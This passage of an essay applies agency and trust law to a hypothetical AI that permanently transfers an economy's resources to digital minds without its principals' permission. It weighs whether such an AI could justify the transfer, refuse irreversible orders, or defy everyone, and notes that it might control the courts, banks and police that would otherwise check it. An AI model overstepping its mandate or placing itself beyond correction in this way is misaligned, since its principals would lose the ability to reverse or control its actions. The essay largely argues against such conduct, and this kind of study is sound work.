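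The AI might say that the future beneficiaries it means are the digital minds. It could owe them something if the citizens had named them in the mandate. Otherwise it would be adding beneficiaries, like a trustee who pays a grandson on condition that he pass the money to an uncle the settlor left out. Some of these minds would also exist only if the transfer went ahead, and philosophers disagree about whether you can wrong someone by not creating them.

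### When no court stands above the agent

When a broker or trustee makes a mistake, someone can usually undo it or make them pay for it. Once an AI had transferred most of an economy, its former principals might be unable to take anything back. It would make little sense for them to sue for damages, because the AI or its chosen recipients would control the money. Courts also rely on banks and police to carry out their orders, and the banks and police might be taking orders from the AI.

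The legal rules would then be useless as a threat, which makes Kolt's doubts about enforcement against AI agents much more serious. The rules could still influence what developers build. Older law often demanded stronger justification for acts that were harder to reverse. A ship's captain could borrow money more easily than he could sell the ship, and Jerry Strunk's mother couldn't consent to the removal of his kidney without a court's approval. If the same pattern holds, permanently transferring an economy should need the clearest permission. An agent that nobody can hold to account afterwards also has a weaker case for acting first and explaining later.

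Irreversibility can also be a reason to refuse an order. Suppose the humans ordered the AI to destroy every digital mind and all the knowledge needed to make another. Obeying could not be undone, whereas refusing would leave the decision open. The rules generally let an agent who can't accept an instruction resign. But resigning properly means handing back control, as the wheat brokers in Chicago should have done, and the humans might then carry out the order themselves. An AI that followed these rules strictly would sometimes let people make a terrible and permanent mistake. Ensuring that it never did so would require giving it some power to defy everyone, which it might use when it is wrong.

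Private law also tends to treat the principal as a single decision-maker. Robert McCoy could decide for himself what he wanted his lawyer to say, but the people of an entire economy will disagree with one another. Gabriel mentions results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, which show that any rule for combining individual rankings must violate some fairly mild conditions. Any instruction from "the humans" will therefore depend partly on the voting rule they used. The minority who wanted to share resources with digital minds might reasonably complain that the majority's order isn't theirs. If the law let them, they could give away their own resources, and the AI could loyally help them do it, but this wouldn't entitle the AI to give away everyone else's.

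The AI's mandate may be more like a constitution than a contract with a broker. Constitutions bind later majorities, and judges sometimes refuse to apply popular laws that conflict with them, so a mandate that resists this year's voters is less strange than it looks under agency law. But living people can usually amend a constitution, and a judge who strikes down a law doesn't also run the treasury. The AI, by contrast, would interpret the mandate, carry it out and control whatever its opponents might use to stop it. Kolt and colleagues have a similar worry about AI systems that help write the laws that govern AI, because such systems would in effect make their own rules without legitimate authority. One possible response is to ensure that humans can still make the important legal decisions.

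Trustees who are unsure of their powers can ask a court for directions. The AI may have no court to ask, but it could do something similar by publishing its model of what people would want, letting critics examine it, and asking for a vote. If the model is accurate and the AI's principals are close to agreeing with it, this may persuade some of them. If they would need centuries of reflection to agree, the AI will lose the vote and should leave the resources where they are.
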